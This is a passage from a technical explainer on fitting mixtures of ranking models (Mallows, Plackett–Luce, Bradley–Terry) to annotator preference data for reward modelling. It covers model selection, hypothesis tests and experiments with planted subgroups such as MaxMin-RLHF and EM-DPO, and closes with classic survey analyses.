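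Averaged over annotators, this depends on the data only through each item's average position $\bar r_i$, so the best centre is the order $\rho$ that maximises $\sum_i \rho_i \bar r_i$. Suppose item $i$ has a better average position than item $j$, but $\rho$ places $i$ behind $j$. Swapping them raises the sum by the positive amount $(\rho_i-\rho_j)(\bar r_j - \bar r_i)$. The best centre therefore has no such pair and lists the items by average position, which is the Borda order.

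*Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* (Crispino, Mollica and colleagues, 2022) traces this result to a 1978 paper and notes that later software searched for the centre instead of using it. *MSmix*, an R package built on the result (Crispino, Mollica and Modugno, 2024), fitted one component to 100 rankings of ten items in 0.004 seconds, while a package that searches for the centre took nine minutes.

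With the Kendall distance, the best centre is the Kemeny ranking, the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements. It can differ from the Borda order. Suppose three annotators give the order A, B, C and two give B, C, A. B has 7 Borda points and A has 6, so a Spearman–Mallows model has its centre at B, A, C. But three of the five annotators prefer A to B. The order A, B, C contradicts 4 judgements and B, A, C contradicts 5, so a Kendall–Mallows model has its centre at A, B, C.

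Vitelli and colleagues note that finding the best centre for a Mallows model is NP-hard in many cases, so no known method is fast for every large problem. A computer can still check all 362,880 orders of nine responses. For longer lists, analysts usually use the Borda order as an approximation or as the starting point for a search.

Under the conditions described earlier, the Spearman version therefore estimates, for each group, the order that a reward model would learn from that group alone.

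### What Plackett–Luce mixtures assume differently

A Plackett–Luce mixture replaces each component's centre and noise level with a weight for every response. EM works the same way, except that its M-step estimates these weights. The weights can describe a group with one clear favourite and several near-ties, whereas a Mallows component with the Kendall distance has a single noise level for every pair of neighbours in its central ranking. Pearce and Erosheva (2023) add in *Modeling Preferences* that the Plackett–Luce family can handle judges who saw different subsets of the items, as annotators usually do.

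The Plackett–Luce model assumes Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on which other options are available. Fang and colleagues mention the usual objection, the red bus–blue bus problem. If a developer adds a near-copy of A, the copy should mainly attract people who would have chosen A, but under the axiom it draws from A and B in proportion to their popularity. Annotators can therefore violate the axiom even if they all come from one population.

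### Fits to the two example pools

For three responses and the Kendall distance, $Z(\phi) = (1+\phi)(1+\phi+\phi^2)$. The single Mallows population fitted earlier to both pools has $\phi = 0.717$ and $Z = 3.832$. The 120 annotators reverse 144 pairs in total, so its log-likelihood is

$$144\ln 0.717 - 120\ln 3.832 = -47.9 - 161.2 = -209.1$$

for both pools.

With two components, the divided pool separates perfectly. Each component always produces its own central ranking, and the log-likelihood rises to

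$$72\ln 0.6 + 48\ln 0.4 = -36.8 - 44.0 = -80.8.$$

The noisy pool has much less room for improvement. No model can do better than match the observed frequencies exactly, which gives

$$40\ln\tfrac{40}{120} + 80\ln\tfrac{16}{120} = -43.9 - 161.2 = -205.1.$$

Two Mallows components reach this limit. One describes the 24 annotators (20%) from the first section who always answer A, B, C, and the other describes the 96 (80%) who answer at random.

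The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) weighs the improvement against the extra parameters:

$$\text{BIC} = -2\ell + p\ln N,$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters and the lowest value wins. One Mallows component has one continuous parameter, its noise level. Two components have three, since the first group's share also counts. Central rankings are not continuous quantities, and this calculation leaves them out of $p$. Counting them would favour one component more strongly.

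| Model | Parameters | Divided pool: log-likelihood | Divided pool: BIC | Noisy pool: log-likelihood | Noisy pool: BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Mallows component | 1 | −209.1 | 422.9 | −209.1 | 422.9 |
| Two Mallows components | 3 | −80.8 | 175.9 | −205.1 | 424.6 |
| One Plackett–Luce component | 2 | −205.7 | 421.0 | −210.0 | 429.6 |
| Two Plackett–Luce components | 5 | −80.8 | 185.5 | at most −205.1 | at least 434.2 |

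Under either type of model, BIC selects two components for the divided pool and one for the noisy pool. The evidence is overwhelming for the divided pool, but for the noisy pool the one- and two-component Mallows models differ by only 1.7 in BIC.

The single Plackett–Luce component also shows that a badly wrong model can look reasonable in a summary. Its weights for the divided pool are 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, so the predicted number of first places for B is 48, but B never comes first in that pool.

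### Choosing the number of components

BIC is known to sometimes select too many components for ranking data. Crispino and colleagues found the Spearman–Mallows mixture prone to overfitting, so instead of taking the lowest BIC, they plotted BIC against the number of components and looked for the "elbow", the point after which it stops falling steeply. Even with this more cautious rule and the correct noise model, when they simulated single populations ranking ten items, they found more than one component in 13% of samples of 50 rankings and 9% of samples of 200, but in none of the samples of 500 or more.

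The same rule wrongly split 6–18% of the simulated populations when there were 500 annotators and each ranking was missing its lowest two to six positions, compared with at most 1% when the rankings were complete. Apparent subgroups are therefore less trustworthy when an annotation form collects only the top few responses.

In simulations with two to four real groups, 25 items and 2,000 rankings, the method found the correct number of groups at least 96% of the time. It put almost nobody in the wrong group when the groups were well separated, and 10–14% of people when they overlapped most.

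The integrated complete likelihood (ICL) adds a penalty for unclear memberships. One common form is

$$\text{ICL} = \text{BIC} - 2\sum_{j}\sum_{g} z_{jg}\ln z_{jg}.$$

The divided pool has no unclear memberships, so its ICL for two components is still 175.9. In the noisy pool, each of the 40 annotators who answered A, B, C has a 60% chance of being one of the 24 certain people. This uncertainty raises the two-component score from 424.6 to 478.5, far above the 422.9 for one component. ICL suits a developer who wants to assign annotators to groups, but it will miss real groups whose answers overlap heavily. Even if the noisy pool really consisted of certain people and guessers, a developer using ICL would still choose one component.

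Bayesian methods replace single best estimates with a range of plausible values. The R package *BayesMallows* (Sørensen, Crispino and colleagues, 2019) draws thousands of plausible combinations of centres, noise levels and memberships, and reports each annotator's probability of belonging to each group. It accepts incomplete rankings and pairwise comparisons, even when an annotator's comparisons contradict each other. Users have to check for label switching, in which two groups swap labels partway through the run, making averages over the run meaningless.

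Users of Sørensen and colleagues' package must choose the number of groups themselves. In the example Sørensen and colleagues give, 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They fitted models with one to ten groups and plotted the total distance between people and the centre of their group. The curve levelled off at around five groups, so they chose five, though they admitted that the plot was "not clear-cut". Their results differed somewhat from those of Vitelli and colleagues for the same data because the earlier analysis contained a software bug.

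A plot of total distance against the number of centres can suggest groups where none exist. Suppose an analyst chooses the centres to minimise the total distance from each person in the noisy pool to the nearest centre. The total falls from 144 with one centre to 64 with two, and then only to 48 with three, which looks like an elbow at two. But if 120 people ranked at random and each order was equally common, the totals would be 180, 80 and 60, which also have an elbow at two.

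Pearce and Erosheva treat the number of components as unknown and give it a prior distribution, instead of fitting a separate model for each number. This gives a posterior probability for one group, two groups and so on. These probabilities express the uncertainty better than choosing a single number does, although the prior can influence them when the pool is small.

Held-out likelihood needs no prior or penalty. The analyst fits each model to some annotators and checks how much probability it gives to the others' rankings. With 24 annotators held out from the divided pool, the two-component model should beat the one-component model by about 26 log-likelihood points. For the noisy pool, even a perfect two-component fit would lead by only 0.8 points on average, while chance would move the difference by about 1.2 points in either direction. Repeating the split helps use all the data but adds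 no information beyond the 120 single rankings.

### Testing one component against two

An analyst might use a likelihood-ratio test to decide whether a second component is needed. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, which is 256.6 for the divided pool and 7.9 for the noisy one. Analysts normally compare it with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. With two extra parameters, the noisy pool would have a p-value of 0.02, and an analyst would conclude that it contains a second group.

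That p-value is wrong because mixtures break the conditions that the chi-squared approximation requires. If there is only one group, the second group's share is zero, at the edge of its possible range, and the second centre and noise level have no effect on the data. The fitting procedure can then choose whichever centre and noise level best match some accidental pattern, so the statistic tends to be larger than the approximation predicts. John Hartigan showed in 1985 that for mixtures of normal distributions the statistic can grow without limit as the sample grows.

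The parametric bootstrap finds the correct comparison by simulation. The analyst fits one component, draws many artificial pools of 120 rankings from it, and fits both one and two components to each. The p-value is the share of artificial pools whose statistic is at least as large as the real pool's. The package by Crispino and colleagues can draw such pools from a fitted single component, but it uses them to calculate confidence intervals.

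For the noisy pool, the bootstrap p-value cannot be much above 0.10, because in every artificial pool two components can gain at most as much as a model that matches all six frequencies exactly. That model's gain approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and reaches 7.9 in about 10% of pools. Running the simulation is the only way to tell whether the p-value falls below 0.05. Even if it did, the best-fitting second component would consist of random answers rather than people who prefer C.

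Universal inference, which Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan introduced in 2020, avoids both the approximation and the simulation. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) describes the procedure. The analyst splits the data into two parts, $D_0$ and $D_1$, fits the two-component model to $D_1$ and the one-component model to $D_0$, and compares both on $D_0$:

$$\lambda = 2\big[\ell_{D_0}(\text{two components fitted to } D_1) - \ell_{D_0}(\text{one component fitted to } D_0)\big].$$

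At the 5% level, the test rejects one component if $\lambda > 2\ln 20 = 5.99$. If the pool really has one component, a model chosen without looking at $D_0$ has a likelihood ratio against the true model on $D_0$ that averages at most 1, so the ratio exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time. The one-component model fitted to $D_0$ has at least as high a likelihood there as the true model, which only makes rejection harder. The argument works for any sample size and any type of mixture.

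If each example pool splits into two halves with identical frequencies, $\lambda$ is 128 for the divided pool and 3.9 for the noisy one, so the test finds two components only in the divided pool. The test uses universal inference, which reduces its power. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) found universal inference markedly more conservative than a valid ordinary test in an experiment with normal mixtures of known shares. A rejection is strong evidence against one component of the assumed type, but with a small pool the test can easily fail to reject when two groups exist.

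### How much data the guarantees require

EM is not guaranteed to find the true groups. Awasthi and colleagues gave the first algorithm that provably finds them for two Mallows groups in polynomial time. It uses how often items appear in the first three places. In a single Mallows group, the item at position $i$ of the central ranking comes first with probability proportional to $\phi^{i-1}$. A mixture combines the first-place frequencies of its two groups, but the frequencies of sets of three top items contain enough structure to separate the groups.

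The theorem holds however close together the two centres are. The number of rankings required rises as the smaller group shrinks, and as either group's answers approach complete randomness or complete agreement. In the simulations where EM did badly, this algorithm recovered both centres in every run when they differed on at least 24 pairs, but in only 10% of runs when they differed on two. The theorem does not give a practical sample size, because its error tolerance includes a factor of $1/n^{22}$, which is $10^{-22}$ for ten items.

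*Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* extended the guarantee to any fixed number of groups, $k$. Besides the separation between groups mentioned earlier, Liu and Moitra's proof requires each group to differ from random ranking by a total variation distance of at least $\mu$, and it requires at least $10k^2$ items, which is 40 for two groups and 90 for three. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine items, so the guarantee doesn't cover their rankings, although a particular mixture of such short rankings may still be recoverable.

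They also proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least $(1/\mu)^{2k-1}$ rankings to recover $k$ groups to within a distance $\mu$. For $\mu = 0.1$, that is 1,000 rankings for two groups, 100,000 for three and ten million for four. Groups as different as those in the divided pool need far fewer. But if a developer reports five subtly different groups from a few hundred annotators, the data could not support that claim in the worst case.

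### Groups that share a consensus

Collas and Irurozki (2021), in *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings*, study pools in which careful and careless annotators want the same thing. Both components have the same centre and differ only in noise:

$$P(r) = \omega\,\frac{\phi_1^{\,d(r,\rho)}}{Z(\phi_1)} + (1-\omega)\,\frac{\phi_2^{\,d(r,\rho)}}{Z(\phi_2)}, \qquad \phi_1 < \phi_2.$$

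They call the first group experts. Their method computes each ranking's average distance to all the others. Experts' rankings are close to the consensus and therefore to one another, so their average distances are lower. A standard clustering algorithm can then use these averages to split the rankings into two groups.

The method provably separates experts from non-experts with high probability if non-experts are, on average, more than twice as far from the consensus as experts and the sample is large enough. Suppose half the annotators are experts who reverse 4 of the 36 pairs among nine responses, while the others reverse 12. For 95% certainty, the formula gives a sample size of about 2,400 rankings of the same nine responses. In a simulation with 40 experts and 60 non-experts, who each ranked their top 10 of 30 items, the method misclassified fewer than 10% of people in almost all cases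 once non-experts were at least nine times as far from the consensus as experts.

Their expert Borda count uses this separation. It identifies the experts, orders the top items from the experts' rankings alone, and fills in the remaining positions from everyone's rankings. In ten simulated samples, each with 4 experts and 40 much noisier voters, it recovered the true order more accurately than the ordinary Borda count. Discarding most votes for the top positions helps here because the 40 noisy voters would otherwise outweigh the 4 experts.

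The method assumes a shared consensus without testing for one. In the divided pool, an annotator who answered A, B, C has an average distance of about 1.2 from the others, and one who answered C, B, A has an average distance of about 1.8. The method would label the larger camp of 72 experts and the smaller camp of 48 non-experts, and the expert Borda count would return A, B, C. A developer should therefore fit components with free centres first, and use the expert method only if the centres agree.

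They also tested the model on a survey in which 98 students ranked five words by their association with "idea", and they added up to 196 simulated random rankings to the data. The concentric mixture had a higher likelihood than a single Mallows model, which is consistent with the added random rankings. But the comparison did not penalize the mixture's extra parameters, so it does not show how often the method would detect a careless group when there is none.

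### Spurious components from the wrong noise model

Like the goodness-of-fit test, all these methods depend on the assumed form of the noise. If the real noise has a different form, a second component can improve the fit by compensating for the mismatch, even when all annotators come from one population.

*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that under even slight misspecification of the component family, the posterior probability of any particular number of components goes to zero as the sample grows, because larger samples favor extra components that correct ever smaller errors. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) explains that placing a prior on the number does not help, since that approach is consistent only when the component family is right. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*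 (2015), which developed the approach, gives the same warning.

Rankings of a fixed list need only finitely many components, because the list has a finite number of orders. With three responses, six components can reproduce any frequencies in which every order occurs. But the wrong noise model can still make one group look like two. If the noisy pool's annotators are all equally unreliable, BIC correctly selects one Mallows component for 120 people. With the same proportions, it still selects one for 150 people but selects two for 165. At 1,200 people, BIC favors two by 65 points, and universal inference would also reject a single Mallows component.

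Trying several noise models is a partial remedy. Crispino and colleagues fitted five kinds of mixture to a survey in which 130 students ranked seven sports. They selected two groups with Plackett–Luce and with Mallows models using the Spearman, Kendall and Cayley distances, but only one group with the Hamming distance. The Cayley distance counts the exchanges of any two items needed to turn one ranking into the other, and the Hamming distance counts the items in different positions. In the best-fitting model, the larger group preferred individual sports and the smaller one team sports. This split is easy to interpret, and agreement among four models makes it more credible, but all four could still misdescribe the noise in a similar way.

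Another remedy is to make the noise model for a single group more flexible before adding a second centre. The generalised Mallows model has a separate noise level for each stage of the ranking, so it can represent annotators who rank the top items more carefully than the bottom ones. An analyst can also add a component of completely random answers to every model under comparison. One centre plus random answers fits the noisy pool exactly at any sample size, so a second centre cannot improve the fit. The same model fits the divided pool badly, because random answers would produce all six orders and that pool contains only two.

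The best way to check the groups a mixture finds is to compare them with information that wasn't in the rankings. Crispino and colleagues applied their mixture to 64 tumours of four known types, each represented by a ranking of 60 genes by activity. Without using the diagnoses, the model assigned 63 tumours to the correct type, compared with 53 for a standard clustering method. The researchers had set the number of groups to four and selected the genes whose activity varied most, so this was easier than finding groups in a new pool of annotators. Annotators also have no known types to check against, and the nearest substitute is the second set of prompts described earlier.

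## Experiments with planted subgroups

Researchers can check a fitted mixture against known groups by simulating annotators whose preferences they choose. These experiments can test whether the mixture predicts choices better than a single reward model and whether it recovers the planted groups. Most of the experiments below measured only prediction, although better prediction is often taken as evidence of recovery.

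### A planted minority

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single reward model can fail to capture a minority's preferences. In the paper's first experiment, 80% of the preference data came from a simulated group that favoured positive film reviews and 20% from a group that favoured short ones. After training on the combined data, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews, but they did not reflect the minority's preference for short ones.

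Their second experiment used a larger language model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as the annotators. One group preferred responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers varied the ratio of the groups and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column is calculated from their results.

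| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Both groups, weighted equally | Both groups, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model was less accurate than chance for the minority. A developer might not notice, because test data with the same 10:1 mix would give an overall accuracy of 68.9%, about the same as with groups of equal size.

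Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the gap between the pooled reward and a minority's own reward. This limit rises as the minority's share shrinks. The divided pool shows why, since 60% of its annotators prefer A to B. That rate is 40 percentage points below the larger camp's rate of 100% and 60 points above the smaller camp's rate of 0%.

To find the groups, the experiments used a version of the EM algorithm that assigns each user entirely to the reward model that gives that user's labels the highest probability. The algorithm then retrains each model on its own users and repeats. With 30 training users from each group, every user was in the correct group after the fourth iteration. The results were similar for two other pairs of groups, one split between preferring concise and informative responses and the other between preferring friendly and unfriendly ones.

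This is direct evidence that clustering can recover planted groups, but the test was easy because the groups had opposite preferences and equal sizes, and the researchers set the number of groups to two. The clustering result does not cover unequal groups, the case in which the single reward model had failed the minority.

The researchers then trained one language model to maximise the reward of whichever group was currently worst off. GPT-4 compared this model's responses with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The new model won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standard and 60.0% by the second's. A model trained with a single reward at a 10:1 ratio won 55.1% and 45.1%. These figures are rough because the test used only 50 prompts.

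### How EM-DPO infers types of annotator

Chidambaram and colleagues adapted EM to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO takes the reward of a response to be the change in its log-probability during training:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the language model before this training, $\pi$ is the current one, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss trains the language model directly.

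Their method, EM-DPO, starts with $K$ copies of the language model, one for each suspected type of annotator. A standard clustering algorithm supplies the first guess at who belongs to which type. The E-step then calculates the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice}_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\eta_l\prod_j P_l(\text{choice}_{ij})}.$$

Here $\eta_k$ is type $k$'s share of the population, and $P_k(\text{choice}_{ij})$ is the probability that copy $k$ gives to annotator $i$'s $j$-th choice, which can be among two or more responses. The M-step updates the shares as in a Mallows mixture and trains each copy with DPO on everyone's labels, weighting annotator $i$'s labels by $\gamma_{ik}$.

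An annotator's type is much easier to infer from many labels than from one. Suppose two types are equally common, and on every question the first type picks the longer response 60% of the time and the second type 40% of the time. An annotator who picks the longer response on a single question has a 60% chance of belonging to the first type. If an annotator answers 32 questions and picks the longer response 19 times and the shorter one 13 times, the odds of belonging to the first type are $1.5^{6}$ to 1, a probability of about 92%.

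Like the theorem about choices from three responses, the formula assumes that the assignment of prompts is unrelated to type.

### Combining the policies

EM-DPO produces $K$ language models, but a developer may not know which type a new user belongs to. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore train one further model that limits the worst regret of any type. If $\pi_k$ is the language model trained for type $k$, the regret of that type under a model $\pi$ is

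$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k],$$

the reward the type loses by receiving $\pi$'s responses instead of those from its own model. The approach of Chakraborty and colleagues raises the lowest reward, so a group that is hard to please can take priority even when it already has the best model it could get. With regret, such a group has nothing left to gain.

The version they tested starts with equal weights for all types. It runs DPO for a few batches, calculates each type's regret, gives more weight to types with high regret, and repeats this for 20 rounds. They also describe a version that needs less compute and no further training, which picks one of the $K$ models at random for each response. The probabilities of picking each model come from solving a zero-sum game between a player who chooses the mix and an opponent who picks the type with the highest regret.

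### What the EM-DPO experiments found

The first experiment used real opinion polls to simulate 1,500 annotators from four countries. Each annotator answered 32 questions, for a total of 48,000 comparisons. For example, a simulated Mexican supported using the army against drug traffickers with 84% probability, the share of Mexicans polled who gave that answer. The rejected response was another answer chosen at random.

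Chidambaram and colleagues scored the method by finding, for each country, the language model in the set that suited it best. The table shows how often that model ranked the annotator's chosen answer above the rejected one.

| Training method | Britain (15%) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per country, countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |
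| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Clustering by text, then DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| One model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

Average accuracy was 73.5% for EM-DPO and 73.0% for a single model, so finding types barely improved it. EM-DPO led more clearly in reward margin, the average gap in reward between the chosen and rejected answers. For Pakistan, its margin was 1.62, compared with 1.19 for the single model. It even exceeded the 1.18 of the model trained on the known country. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found structure within the countries. The margin can also grow because a model becomes more confident without changing which answers it prefers.

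Neither measure shows how many annotators EM-DPO assigned to the right country, although the researchers knew everyone's country.

The second experiment planted three personalities. Each annotator gave only one label, choosing the phrase that best fitted their personality. The first two personalities had exactly opposite preferences and each made up 30% of the population. A typical phrase associated with openness would beat a neutral phrase 95% of the time for the first personality and 5% of the time for the second. The researchers ran EM-DPO once with choices from two phrases and once with choices from three, to test the theorem that choices from three options can reveal subgroups that choices from two cannot.

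| Training method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per personality, personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Offering three options improved accuracy for the two opposed personalities, as the theorem predicts. Accuracy did not improve for the third personality, as it should have if part of the gain came from a choice among three options carrying more information than a choice between two. Even with three options, accuracy for the opposed pair remained about 18 percentage points below the accuracy with known personalities. Identifiability guarantees recovery from unlimited data, while this experiment had a finite sample and one label per person.

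The number of types was also hard to recover. The researchers tried several values of $K$ on validation data from each planted group and chose four types for both experiments, although the second had only three personalities.

In the country experiment, combining the models reduced the worst regret to 1.73, compared with 3.18 for one ordinary DPO model. In the personality experiment, it reduced the worst regret from 4.14 to 3.44. These regrets are calculated for the four types that EM-DPO inferred, so if those types do not match the planted groups, a low regret does not guarantee that every planted group is well served.

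### Planted criteria instead of planted people

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry reward models in which the prompt determines the weights:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w)-r_k(x,y_l)\big).$$

The weights $f_k(x)$ let the model rely on one component for a physics question and another for a request for a joke.

The planted groups in this experiment were rating criteria. The HelpSteer2 dataset contains ratings of each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Shen and colleagues made a set of comparisons for each criterion, with the higher-rated response as the winner, and mixed the sets without giving the model the criterion used for each comparison. They did the same with nine criteria from another dataset, RPR. The model had no annotator identifiers, so it could not link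 labels from the same person.

For each criterion, they again reported the best component. Its accuracy averaged 92.1% on RPR and 81.1% on HelpSteer2, compared with 65.9% and 76.3% for a single reward model. Part of this lead comes from using the test data to choose the component. When the model instead set the weights from 50 labelled examples per criterion, the averages fell to 82.2% and 78.3%. On the creativity criterion, it then scored 62.9%, below the single reward model's 68.1%.

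The components did not match the planted criteria one to one. On HelpSteer2, with five criteria and five components, three components had nearly the same accuracy as one another on every criterion and did best on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The other two did best on complexity and verbosity. Shen and colleagues note that the criteria are correlated, so two kinds of component may be a fair summary of the data. A developer who knew only the fitted model still could not tell that there were five criteria.

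Adding more components than necessary hardly changed the accuracy of the best ones, so high accuracy does not show that the number of components is right.

### A recovery study for mixed orderings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested recovery more systematically. Most of their preference data came from seven open-weight language models, which compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They also analysed human answers to the self-driving car dilemmas.

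The first experiment tested whether any single set of scores could explain the choices. If each item has one score and the noise is independent, the choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that a higher-scoring item should win at least as often as a lower-scoring one against the same rival. The language models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly every task. However, the test would not detect the camps in the divided pool, because all three pairs split 60–40, which satisfies the rule.

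Their mixture combines several Bradley–Terry orderings with random answers:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_{k}\pi_k\Big[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\Big].$$

Each component $k$ has a share $\pi_k$, a score $\theta_{ik}$ for each item $i$, and a probability $\alpha_k$ of answering by coin flip. The model allows up to five components, and its prior favours a small number.

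To check whether the fitting procedure works, Chawla and colleagues simulated data from the same model and fitted it 720 times. They planted one, two, three or five components and varied both the correlation between the components' scores and the amount of random answering. Recovery was good in most settings. In an example with one component, the estimated scores matched the true ones almost exactly. In an example with five, the correlation between true and estimated scores was still 0.95, with most of the error in the smallest components.

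Recovery failed under two conditions:

- **Many components with highly correlated scores.** Such components agree on most pairs, so only a few comparisons can tell them apart, and each component accounts for only a small part of the data.
- **Mostly random answers.** This caused failure whatever the number of components. At $\alpha = 0.9$, a pair on which a component has a certain preference splits only 55–45.

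Both conditions are plausible for annotators of language model responses. Groups that disagree about style may agree that a wrong answer is worse than a right one, and many comparisons involve two responses of similar quality.

The runs with one component are a valuable control because they test whether the method finds groups in a pool that has none. Chakraborty and colleagues and Chidambaram and colleagues both planted at least two groups in every experiment, so their results do not show how often their methods would divide a single population. The simulated data in the control runs followed the fitted model's assumptions about noise, so these runs do not test for the spurious components that the wrong noise model can create.

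### Better prediction without true groups

Chawla and colleagues also tested prediction on held-out pairs of items. The mixture usually matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on the self-driving car dilemmas and the half-lives. Half-lives have correct answers, so the gain there is unlikely to come from groups with different values. Chawla and colleagues attribute components in the factual tasks to consistent confusion about particular items. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 cities, Denver ranked 41st in the largest component but third in two others with a combined share of 41%.

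In the human answers to the dilemmas, the largest component (59%) favored protecting children and pregnant women, and another (26%) favored protecting doctors and executives. The model assigns components to comparisons rather than to people, so the 26% component could represent about a quarter of the respondents or about a quarter of each respondent's decisions. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that no evidence beyond the choices themselves has yet confirmed the components.

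Shen and colleagues prove that if the population is a mixture, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no amount of training can remove, compared with a predictor that knows which group produced each label. In the divided pool, someone who knows an annotator's group can predict every choice. Without that knowledge, even the true two-group model can only give A a 60% chance of beating B, and a single model's 57% is almost as good. A mixture model therefore improves prediction most when an annotator's earlier labels, or the prompt, indicate the group.

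A separate score should measure how well the fitted groups recover the planted ones, such as the share of annotators placed in the correct group after the two sets of groups are matched as closely as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues reported this kind of result, as did Collas and Irurozki for their simulated experts and non-experts.

### When differences are gradual

Planted groups usually have sharp boundaries and no consistent differences among their members. In the country experiment, each simulated Mexican's answers were drawn independently from the national distribution, so two simulated Mexicans differed only by chance. Real Mexicans who disagree about one policy may also disagree predictably about others, and those differences could be larger than the differences between countries. Chidambaram and colleagues expect real preferences to lie on a continuous spectrum and treat discrete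 types as an approximation.

A two-group model can predict well even when annotators don't form separate groups. Suppose their taste for long responses follows a bell curve. Splitting them at the average and assigning each half its mean taste accounts for 64% of the variance in taste. A two-group model could therefore beat a single reward model by a wide margin, even though annotators just either side of the split want nearly the same thing.

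Some recent methods model gradual differences between annotators directly. *PEBS* (2026) adjusts the reward model for each annotator but pulls the estimates towards the average, so that a few labels don't change them too much. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace the fixed $\beta$ in DPO with a continuous distribution, so that preferences can vary in strength. Their distributions allow only positive values, so the model can represent weak and strong versions of a shared preference but not a group with the opposite preference. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, point out that a new annotator may not match any model in a fixed set of reward models.

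Groups of real people also differ less than planted subgroups can. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) describes an analysis that divided 21 workers into two clusters. The clusters' separate reward models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three accuracies are so close to chance that the small gain is weak evidence about whether the clusters are real.

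## What classic ranking surveys show

Real respondents are a harder test than simulated ones because nobody knows their true groups in advance. Statisticians have analysed a few surveys so often that we can compare several methods on the same rankings. Within each survey, every respondent ranked the same items, and for some surveys, facts from outside the rankings help us judge the groups.

### Political goals in Germany

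A German survey asked 2,262 people to rank four political goals: (A) maintaining order in the nation, (B) giving people more say in government decisions, (C) fighting rising prices and (D) protecting freedom of speech. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart had argued in 1977 that older Europeans, who had lived through war, cared most about material security, while some younger ones cared more about liberty and democracy. He called people materialists if their top two goals were A and C, postmaterialists if their top two were B and D, and mixed otherwise.

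In 1989, Marcel Croon fitted a latent class model to the rankings, using a mixture of Plackett–Luce groups. *Mixtures of weighted distance-based models for ranking data* (Lee and Yu, 2012) uses a distance that adds up the differences in position and gives each place in a group's central order its own weight. The model can therefore represent a group that agrees strongly about its top goals and hardly at all about the rest. Choulakian compares both mixtures with Inglehart's classes and with his own TCA procedure.

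| Method | Groups and their shares |
|---|---|
| Inglehart's rule | Materialist 52.5%, postmaterialist 7.7%, mixed 39.8% |
| Croon's latent classes | Prices first 44.9%, order first 32.6%, postmaterialist 22.5% |
| Lee and Yu's mixture | Prices first 35.2%, order first 44.1%, postmaterialist 20.8% |
| TCA | Materialist 71.0%, postmaterialist 20.1%, mixed 7.7%, outliers 1.3% |

Neither mixture has a mixed group, and Lee and Yu concluded that Inglehart's theory did not fit Germany. Choulakian replied that the mixtures had hidden the mixed group and that TCA confirmed the theory by finding it.

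The two classifications match much less closely than you would expect from the group names. Choulakian reports how many people gave each of the 24 possible orders, so we can count the overlap.

| Inglehart's class | TCA materialist | TCA postmaterialist | TCA mixed | TCA outlier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materialist | 1,188 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Postmaterialist | 0 | 173 | 0 | 0 | 173 |
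| Mixed | 417 | 281 | 173 | 30 | 901 |

TCA's mixed group contains only 19% of the people Inglehart called mixed. Its 173 members have fairly specific preferences, since all of them ranked order above prices and 125 put prices last. The name "postmaterialist" also fits TCA's group poorly. Most of its members (281 of 454) are mixed by Inglehart's rule, and 103 ranked fighting rising prices, a materialist goal, first. All 454, however, put order in the bottom half.

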